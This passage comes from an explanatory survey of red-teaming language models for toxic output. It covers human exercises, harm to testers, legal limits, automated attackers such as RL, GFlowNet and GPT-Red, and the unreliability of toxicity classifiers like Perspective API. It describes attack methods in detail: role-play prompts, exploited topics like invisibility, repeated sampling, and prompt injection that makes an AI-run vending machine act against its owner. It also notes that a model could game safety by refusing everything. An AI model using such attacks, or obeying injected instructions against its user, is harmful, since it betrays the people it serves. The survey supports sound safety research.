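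Public exercises bring in people whom a company would not think to hire. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked several large models, and the organizers made it easy enough for novices and even children to join. But each volunteer could complete only one timed task. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that crowds with limited time tend to choose attacks that succeed quickly, which leaves harder ones untested.

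Red-teaming in other languages can find insults that an English-speaking team would miss. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, both in English and in the testers' own languages.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group many Koreans regard as inferior. The testers spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, to produce demeaning stereotypes about people like themselves. They judged 52 of their 82 attacks (63%) successful and 14 ambiguous. An attack took 6.7 exchanges on average, and the longest took 26.

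The most common method was to give the chatbot a prejudiced role, such as a hostile job interviewer, and it worked in 26 of 37 attacks. Testers drew on their own lives for these scenes, and one used a scene that few outsiders would have thought of. He worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a competitive neighborhood hire only graduates of prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot play such a parent gossiping after an interview.

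The 63% can't be compared with Anthropic's 35%, because the models, tasks and conversation lengths differed. Some of the successes may also have been role-play that was permitted.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's and the one at DEF CON, and 104 research papers. They found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting it. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that reassures the public without protecting it much.

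*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China involved in red-teaming or closely related work, which suggest how organizational pressures can weaken testing. Testing often began only after the product was built, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, a method that can't catch politely worded hate. The interviews show that such pressures exist but can't establish how common they are.

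Feffer and colleagues partly answer the charge themselves, reporting that in all six cases red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic tests had apparently missed. The charge of theater therefore applies to what companies claim on the strength of an exercise. Finding ten ways to make a model abusive helps the people who have to fix it, but the public learns little from it about how many other ways remain.

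The Technology Coalition worries instead that outsiders will misread the number of failures companies report. A company may report more failures this year because its testers have improved or made more attempts. If the public punishes whichever company reports the most failures, companies have a reason to search less hard.

The Coalition has an interest in this argument because it represents the companies that such numbers would embarrass. But the argument supports fuller disclosure, since readers can interpret a count of failures only if they know how the testers got it. The Coalition itself advises readers to conclude less from results when context is missing.

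Companies have good reason to keep successful attacks secret, because other people could copy them. Without helping attackers much, companies could still publish who the testers were, what instructions they received, how many attempts they made, which subjects they left out and what the company fixed afterward.

### What the work does to testers

Testers who get a model to produce toxic or explicit output have to read it, and often have to imagine it first. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester looking for racist output may spend the day studying how racists write and imitating them.

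Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming differs from content moderation (removing harmful posts from a website) because red-teamers help to produce the harmful text rather than only reading what other people have written. They may suffer moral injury, which is guilt or shame from acting against their own values, even though they know they are pretending.

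Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, and some stress even when she communicated only by text. This makes the worry plausible, but brief stress in a laboratory is very different from lasting illness.

There is little direct evidence about how the work affects red-teamers. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Much more research covers moderators. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, 93% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), another study of moderators, suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks if their exposure is repetitive and their support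 poor. The research on moderators may not apply to crowdworkers, because it has concentrated on full-time staff, as *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out.

Kim and colleagues surveyed their Korean testers before and after the session. Distress rose sharply, by about one standard deviation. The testers also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their self-esteem as individuals did not measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the 45-minute session was too short, and testers described a sense of purpose in protecting others like themselves. The study had no comparison group. It also can't show how long the distress lasted, because the second survey came straight after the task.

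Anthropic's results from 2022 were much milder. On a scale from 0 to 4, its reviewers gave an average of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But they were reading other testers' conversations and could skip any they disliked, whereas the Korean testers were drawing out insults aimed at themselves. The averages also come from 49 optional survey responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work unbearable may have left before answering.

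As a precaution, Anthropic warned testers about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. It also paid the reviewers by the hour and gave them a group chat where they could talk to each other and to the researchers. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched the rest for distress, and offered them a guided breathing exercise and information about free counseling.

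Ordinary workplaces may do much less to support their testers. Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. In one government project, six junior staff did the testing, while 17 senior engineers worked on the defending side. At another company, managers gradually reassigned the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they thought women were less likely to quit.

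Offering counseling is not enough if testers are afraid to use it. They may worry about their jobs, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about their working conditions. Gillespie and colleagues therefore warn organizers of public exercises that testers may have needed the on-call therapists even if nobody went to see them.

Automation could spare people some of this work, but one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people must first label large amounts of harmful material to train the automated tools.

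### Legal limits on testing

Testers can't simply ask a model for sexual content involving minors and count how often it complies, because producing or possessing the result may be a crime. US federal child pornography law covers images but not prose, and it has no general exception for safety testing. Prosecutors can still charge written material as obscene. Canada's law covers some written material, so the same test of a text model may carry different risks in the two countries.

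The Technology Coalition advises companies to test related content and situations that are lawful. For example, a tester might check whether a model recognizes that a character in an innocent story is a child. The Coalition accepts that testing within these limits reveals less. A model that passes every lawful test may still fail in situations that testers were not allowed to try.

Tests sometimes produce illegal material by accident. Companies must then report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The Coalition has written a standard form that companies can use to explain that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This helps investigators prioritize cases involving real children.

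In November 2025 the British government proposed loosening the restrictions. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Authorized testers could then check directly for failures that others can only infer from tests that use lawful substitutes. They would also have to look at the results, so they would need stronger protection than most red-teamers now get.

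## Red-teaming by machine

Human testers are slow, and the work can distress them, so developers also use language models to write attacks. Most of these methods build on the loop that Perez and colleagues used in 2022 to test DeepMind's Gopher chatbot. An attacker model writes a question x, the target model gives a reply y, and a classifier assigns a score r(x, y), which estimates the probability that the reply is offensive.

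Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. For the classifier, the researchers trained a smaller version of Gopher on conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. A reply counted as offensive if the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5.

### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, gives the attacker no examples. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The heading contained no request for provocative questions, and most of them were small talk about work, family or hobbies.

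Few-shot generation adds examples to the prompt, in this case five of the zero-shot questions. The researchers favored questions that had drawn offensive replies. They picked each question with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the offensiveness score of its reply and T was set to 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

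For the supervised method, they trained the attacker further on zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through these questions so that the attacker would keep writing varied ones.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because the attacker writes new questions during training and the software makes the successful ones more likely. The reward for each question is:

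reward = −ln(1 − r)

The reward is 0.69 when the classifier's score r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker gains most from replies that the classifier scores close to 1. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

With this reward alone, the attacker could settle on one question that always works. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the supervised attacker, which was the starting point for this training. The software minimized:

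α × KL + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The reinforcement learning loss falls as the attacker gets more reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/P₀) over the attacker's own text, where P is the probability the attacker now gives a token and P₀ is the probability the supervised attacker gave it. KL is zero if these probabilities are the same, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on a few questions. A lower α weakens the KL penalty and lets the attacker specialize.

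### One chatbot, many failure rates

The table compares the methods on 2,598 questions each, matching the number of opening questions in the crowdworkers' conversations. The last column gives the number of different three-word phrases as a share of all three-word phrases in the questions, so a higher figure means more variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Different phrases |
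|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The full set of 500,000 zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies. The strongest attacker's questions were much less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to produce questions about invisibility because the chatbot tended to answer them by talking about things like spying on people.

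The 3.7% and 42.3% rates came from the same chatbot, and only the questions differed. The lower rate measures how often the chatbot gives offense during small talk, and the higher one measures how often an attacker can succeed by exploiting a known weakness. If DeepMind had trained the chatbot to handle questions about invisibility, the higher rate would probably have dropped sharply while the lower one hardly changed.

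An attacker can also have a high success rate but find few kinds of failure. Out of 2,598 questions, the strongest attacker got about 1,100 offensive replies and the zero-shot attacker about 96. But the 96 may well have included more kinds of failure, and a developer needs to know about as many kinds as possible to fix the chatbot.

Perez and colleagues sorted the successful zero-shot questions into 100 groups to see what had gone wrong. The chatbot often went along with questions that assumed it would misbehave, and it gave vulgar answers about embarrassing moments. It also repeated a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training text, and a developer could delete those copies.

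People and machines found partly different failures. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations. The crowdworkers relied more on rude questions, as the table shows, while the machine found more innocent questions that drew offensive replies.

The attacking model can be smaller than its target. Using few-shot generation, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher drew offensive replies up to 13.4% of the time, and its questions were more varied than the crowdworkers'.

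Machine-written tests can also uncover biases that the developers hadn't thought to look for. Perez and colleagues had Gopher write names of groups and 100,000 question templates to combine with the names, starting from hostile examples. The chatbot was offensive about white men unusually often and spoke favorably of Jains and Sufi Muslims. They blame the chatbot's standing instructions, which seem to have made it favor minorities whose values matched those instructions.

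### Attacks over a whole conversation

Perez and colleagues also had the attacker and the chatbot take turns for up to eight messages each. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of several methods. When the attacker was trying to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies the chatbot gave in a row, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive too. The researchers conclude that developers should stop offensive conversations as early as possible.

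Some of this pattern would appear even if one offensive reply had no effect on the next, because a conversation about a provocative subject is likely to produce more than one. But the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and language models tend to match the tone of their prompt, so one offensive reply may also make another more likely. Researchers could measure this effect by replacing an offensive reply with a harmless one and continuing the conversation.

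### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

The KL penalty keeps an attacker close to where it started, but it doesn't reward the attacker for trying anything new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added such a reward:

reward = toxicity − β × KL − λ ln P + novelty

Here P is the probability the attacker gave to its question, so the third term favors questions it rarely asks. The novelty term compares each question with all the earlier ones in wording and meaning, and is higher when the question resembles them less. The attacker therefore gets a smaller reward each time it repeats a trick.

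The attacker was a small version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and a hate-speech classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored the replies. When the target was another copy of GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the new attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but with more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-7B, it drew more toxic replies and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues could not get this much toxicity and variety together by strengthening the KL penalty or by making the attacker's word choice more random.

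They also tried rewarding the attacker when the target's replies were varied, a 2023 idea from Stephen Casper and colleagues. This varied the questions less, perhaps because an attacker can get varied replies by repeating old questions.

The curious attacker's most striking result, against Llama-2-7B-chat, is also its least convincing. The model had scored 0% for toxicity in its makers' own test, but the attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier rated as toxic. The four examples in the body of the paper read more like muddled refusals than abuse. One, rated 94% likely to be toxic, explains that a language model can't realistically become a doctor. Another, rated 51%, denies that college football exists. An attacker that learns from a classifier's scores will find prompts whose replies are wrongly rated as toxic as readily as prompts whose replies really are toxic.

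### Attacks in proportion to their reward

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (2024) changed the attacker's goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which an attacker can do by repeating its best question. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to write each question with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the total reward of all possible questions. If there were only three questions, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker would learn to ask them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time. Balancing toxicity against natural wording with the GFlowNet alone is hard in practice, so the method then trains a fresh copy of the attacker on the high-reward questions it has collected.

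Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible question, so the software has to estimate Z, and a bad estimate makes the training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the problem by comparing two questions at a time:

loss = [ln(P(x₁) / P(x₂)) − ln(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

Z cancels out of the ratio. If one question earns three times the reward of another, the loss is zero only when the attacker asks the first three times as often as the second. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward for gibberish, which classifiers sometimes rate as 20% to 30% toxic.

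The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with 1,024 prompts from each method. They sampled five replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the replies' average score from Llama Guard 3, a classifier for many kinds of harm, was above 0.5. They then grouped similar successful attacks to count how many distinct ones each method had found.

Their comparison also included Rainbow Teaming, which spreads its attacks across a fixed grid of subjects and styles, and Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained against several models. The figures are averages over three runs.

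| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

By success rate alone, ordinary reinforcement learning looks as good as Stable-GFlowNet, but it found only three distinct attacks. Jailbreak-R1 looks worst by that measure, but nearly all of its successes, about 75 (7.4% of 1,024), were different from one another. Curiosity did much worse here than in Hong and colleagues' original tests, which used a different target and judge. They had also warned that the weight on novelty may need tuning for each model.

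Variety also made the attacks more useful for fixing the target model. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate copy of the target to refuse each method's attacks. The copy trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks still failed against 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed against only 0.03% of the earlier method's.

Many of the attacks worked on models the attacker had never trained against. About 15% succeeded against Gemma3-4B. The paper gives a rate of 0.51% for gpt-oss-20B, but it also reports 90 distinct successes, and 0.51% would be only five. The rate must therefore be 51%.

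In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), from the Turkish phone company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University, used a GFlowNet to write attacks in Turkish and English. The target was Gemma3-4B, and the judge was Qwen3Guard-8B. An attacker model trained only on example attacks succeeded 8% of the time. After GFlowNet training and retraining on its best attacks, it succeeded 79% of the time, and its attacks were more varied. The attacks included requests for help with crimes as well as requests for insults, so 79% is not a rate for toxic output alone.

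The English attacks worked about as well on a larger version of Gemma, but the Turkish ones were much less effective, perhaps because they were less varied. When Ozcam and colleagues trained the attacker with Llama Guard 3 as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard, the Turkish attacks succeeded more often but became less varied, while the English ones succeeded less often but became more varied.

### Quality-diversity search

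Another approach, called quality-diversity search, is to keep a collection of attacks sorted by kind and try to improve the best one of each kind. Rainbow Teaming, for example, sorts attacks in a grid by subject and style, but the grid has no place for an attack that fits none of the subjects and styles its designers chose.

ToxSearch-S, described by Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, works out the groups as it goes. It starts from 100 harmful questions, which Llama 3.1 8B rewrites and combines into new prompts. The same model answers them, and Perspective API scores the answers for toxicity. The software then measures how different any two prompts are:

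distance = 0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in the replies' Perspective scores

A new prompt joins the nearest group if its distance from that group's most toxic prompt is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where new groups can form. Prompts compete only within their own group, so one very successful family of attacks can't displace the rest.

Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch-S with its predecessor, ToxSearch, and with RainbowPlus, a descendant of Rainbow Teaming. They ran each method seven times, scoring 1,000 replies per run. The highest toxicity reached did not differ significantly between the methods. RainbowPlus found toxic prompts with a wider range of meanings, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters, so which method was more diverse depends on the measure.

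An earlier paper on the method, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), reported a clearer advantage, with a maximum toxicity of 0.73 against 0.47 for the method's predecessor. That comparison used only five runs of each method, and a maximum can depend on a single lucky prompt.

The most toxic groups had few themes in common across runs, so another run would probably find failures that the earlier ones had missed. Each run took nearly 13 hours with a single worker process, or about four hours with four.

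### Many replies to one prompt

An attacker can also keep the same prompt and ask for more replies. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested this on sets of harmful requests, which cover much more than toxic output. They counted a failure if any reply to a request was unsafe. Of 100 requests from one set, AdvBench, Llama-2-7B-chat failed on 9% with 16 replies per request, 18% with 64 and 73% with 1,024.

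If every request had the same risk, a 9% failure rate in 16 tries would rise to 31% in 64 tries and 99.8% in 1,024, according to the repeated-tries formula. The real figures are lower because the risk varies between requests. A few produce a failure early, while others produce none for hundreds of tries. A short test therefore predicts poorly what a patient attacker would achieve, even when the formula is right for each request.

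Generating a thousand full replies takes a lot of compute, and most of them are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues reduced the compute needed by generating 1,024 short beginnings of replies and keeping those that were both plausible and different from one another. They extended these, again discarded the most repetitive, and continued until they had 16 or 64 complete replies. They selected replies using the target model's probabilities and internal state rather than a classifier for harm, so the method could find failures that such a classifier would miss.

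Across four open models and four sets of requests, 16 replies chosen this way included at least one unsafe reply 83% of the time on average, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary replies. With 64 replies, the rates were 96% and 70%. These comparisons slightly overstate the new method's advantage because they don't count the many beginnings it generates and discards. But with 64 replies, the method matched or nearly matched the success rate of 1,024 full replies and took 8% to 29% as long.

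Repeating a harmful request can work as well as searching for a more effective prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, sampling 16 replies to each unchanged AdvBench request gave a success rate of 49%, while the best of five prompt-search methods reached 48% with one reply per prompt. Sampling more replies also raised the success rates of all three search methods tested this way, so a test that samples only one reply per prompt can underestimate the risk.

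The varied failures were also more useful for training. Before retraining, one model gave at least one unsafe reply to 75% of requests when each was tried 64 times. Training it to avoid unsafe replies from ordinary sampling reduced this to 36%, and training it to avoid the more varied ones reduced it to 24%.

### Automated attackers in the training of recent models

Companies now use automated attackers during training as well as in tests. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one model proposes many different goals and a separately trained attacker tries to achieve them. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, moderation models and rule-based scores together determine the attacker's reward. Much of the variety in the attacks comes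 from the list of goals, which makes the attacker less likely to pursue only one kind of failure.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red received a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders received one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could become safe by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

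OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each of its main models from GPT-5.3 onward, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. In a recreation of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Those scenarios tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make a model act against its user. OpenAI gives no results for toxic or explicit output, and self-play may not work as well there because success is harder to verify. In one demonstration, GPT-Red had to make an AI-run vending machine sell an expensive item for 50 cents, and anyone could check whether the price had changed, whereas deciding whether a joke demeans someone takes judgment. An attacker trained at this scale against an unreliable judge could end up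 with thousands of replies like the one about becoming a doctor.

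## How an output is judged toxic

A failure rate is the share of replies that a judge flags as toxic, so a bad judge can make a model look more or less toxic than it is. Testers use four main kinds of judge: people, lists of words or phrases, classifiers trained on labeled examples, and language models that follow a written rubric.

Searching replies for listed phrases takes the fewest resources. A tester looking for abuse can search for slurs, though this misses bigotry that is politely worded. A tester trying jailbreaks can search for refusals such as "I cannot help with that" and count every other reply as a successful attack, but some of those replies are harmless. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that it was false. Refusal matching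 counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal.

A classifier is fast and gives the same text the same score every time unless someone retrains it, but it applies whatever definition of harm its labelers used. A language model with a rubric can apply a provider's own rules and take the user's request into account, though it may misapply those rules, as when OpenAI's test counted permitted translations as failures. People are usually best at reading context, but they are slow and expensive.

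### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API is a classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. At its peak, Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day, many from newspapers moderating comments.

The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1. According to Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, the score is the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat that many readers would miss.

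Even as a likelihood, the score needs care. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a sample in which half the comments were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and toxic text is much rarer than that almost everywhere else. If a score s is accurate for that sample, then in a collection where a share b of the texts is toxic, the probability becomes:

probability = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

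When half the texts are toxic, the probability equals the score. When 2% are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a probability of only about 16%. (The formula assumes that the toxic and harmless texts in the new collection each resemble those in Jigsaw's sample.)

It is also somewhat unclear what the classifier learned to detect. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let labelers mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. It is also uncertain whether rude comments do drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

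Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API against their own judgment before using it for RealToxicityPrompts. On 100 web documents, their labels agreed with the classifier's 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The classifier was trained on comments people wrote on Wikipedia and news sites, which may explain why it did worse on a small model's often incoherent prose.

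Agreement of 80% may be weak evidence that a detector is accurate, because if 90 of the 100 texts had been harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the researchers on 90. The lower correlation is better evidence that Perspective API was less accurate on machine-written text. Such a detector can still show a large difference between two models, but it gives weak support for a difference of two or three points.

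Perspective API ignores the earlier dialogue and reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse near the end of a long reply doesn't affect the score. Conversation AI, the research project connected with the service, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

### Changing scores and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, often without announcing it. To measure the effect, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic openings had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. (The paper reports a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.) Originally, 25,000 full sentences had scored at least 0.75; after rescoring, only about 5,200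 in the whole collection did.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 models partly by the toxicity of their replies. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored replies in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The measured share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same replies. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

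Older scores tend to be higher, so a new model can look safer than an old one merely because researchers scored its output later. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore all texts on the same date before comparing them.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, and that the company won't help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to use the classifier to compare a new model's output with earlier scores, or rerun it to check those scores.

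Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ. The saved scores show how Perspective API behaved when they were collected, but researchers can't use them to recover the version that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020.

The obvious replacements have problems too. Detoxify, a free, downloadable classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, and its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service uses 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would again make scores from different dates hard to compare. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained as a classifier. Researchers can download it and keep a fixed copy, but they can also give it their own definition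 of harm, so two papers that report "Llama Guard scores" may have measured different things.

### Identity terms and dialect

Some of Perspective API's errors mainly affect particular groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early versions of Jigsaw's classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used for training, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

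The Jigsaw researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then tested the classifier on made-up sentences about many identities and calculated the chance that a toxic sentence would score higher than a harmless one. That chance rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary comments. The improvement was small, and Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies that still found Perspective API flagging harmless posts by and about LGBTQ people.

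Classifiers make similar errors on African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective API scored the toxicity of "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and that of a version in the dialect, which its speakers understand as harmless, at 95%. The researchers also trained classifiers on two popular collections of labeled tweets. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26% and 4.5%, respectively.

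Other collections had the same problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of them flagged African American English at substantially higher rates. Both studies used software to guess the dialect of tweets, so some of the dialect labels are probably wrong, but those errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

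Detector errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. A model could seem much safer in Hindi than in English because the detector recognizes fewer Hindi insults.

These biases are hard to notice when researchers use the same detector to clean a model and to test it. Gehman and colleagues, for example, used Perspective API scores to pick the least toxic documents for GPT-2's further training, and then used Perspective API to measure the improvement. If the classifier misses racist text written in a calm tone, that text stays in the training data and similar text goes uncounted in the output. The large drop in toxicity they found is probably real for crude abuse, which the classifier detects well, but it is weaker evidence about polite bigotry.

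### People disagree too

Human labels are the usual standard for checking a classifier, yet people often disagree about what is toxic. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss's kappa can compare more than two.

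Two questions can have similar raw agreement but very different kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets offended them personally and whether anyone might find them offensive. Pairs of workers agreed 74% of the time on the first question and 76% on the second, but kappa was 0.30 for the first and 0.48 for the second. Fewer tweets offended the workers personally, so they would more often have agreed on "no" to that question by chance.

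Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise produced similar figures. For each of 1,000 conversations, Ganguli and colleagues compared the attacker's rating of success with those of three reviewers. Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale, which ran from 0 to 4. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two of them agreed about 80% of the time. The raters had no definition of harm to work from, which probably lowered agreement.

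Ratings depend on the rater, even when the instructions are clear. In the survey reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments, and their ratings varied with their own experience of harassment.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how raters' beliefs affect what they find offensive. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires on subjects such as race, free speech and tradition. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found posts that demeaned Black people (correlation −0.51). Conservatives also found these posts less offensive than liberals did, but they were more offended than liberals by posts that were merely vulgar.

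In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, a setup closer to how researchers usually collect training labels. The links between beliefs and ratings were weaker but mostly in the same direction. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and racist than other raters did.

Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English, which surprised the researchers. Recruiting raters of different races may therefore do little to correct the dialect bias. Telling raters about the dialect seems more promising. In 42.5% of ratings in the 2019 study, raters said a tweet in African American English could offend someone. That share fell to 33.1% when raters were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race.

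A classifier's scores can reflect the views of the people who labeled its training data. On posts that demeaned Black people, Perspective API's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot. Jigsaw has not documented who labeled Perspective's training data, so outsiders can't determine the cause of the difference.

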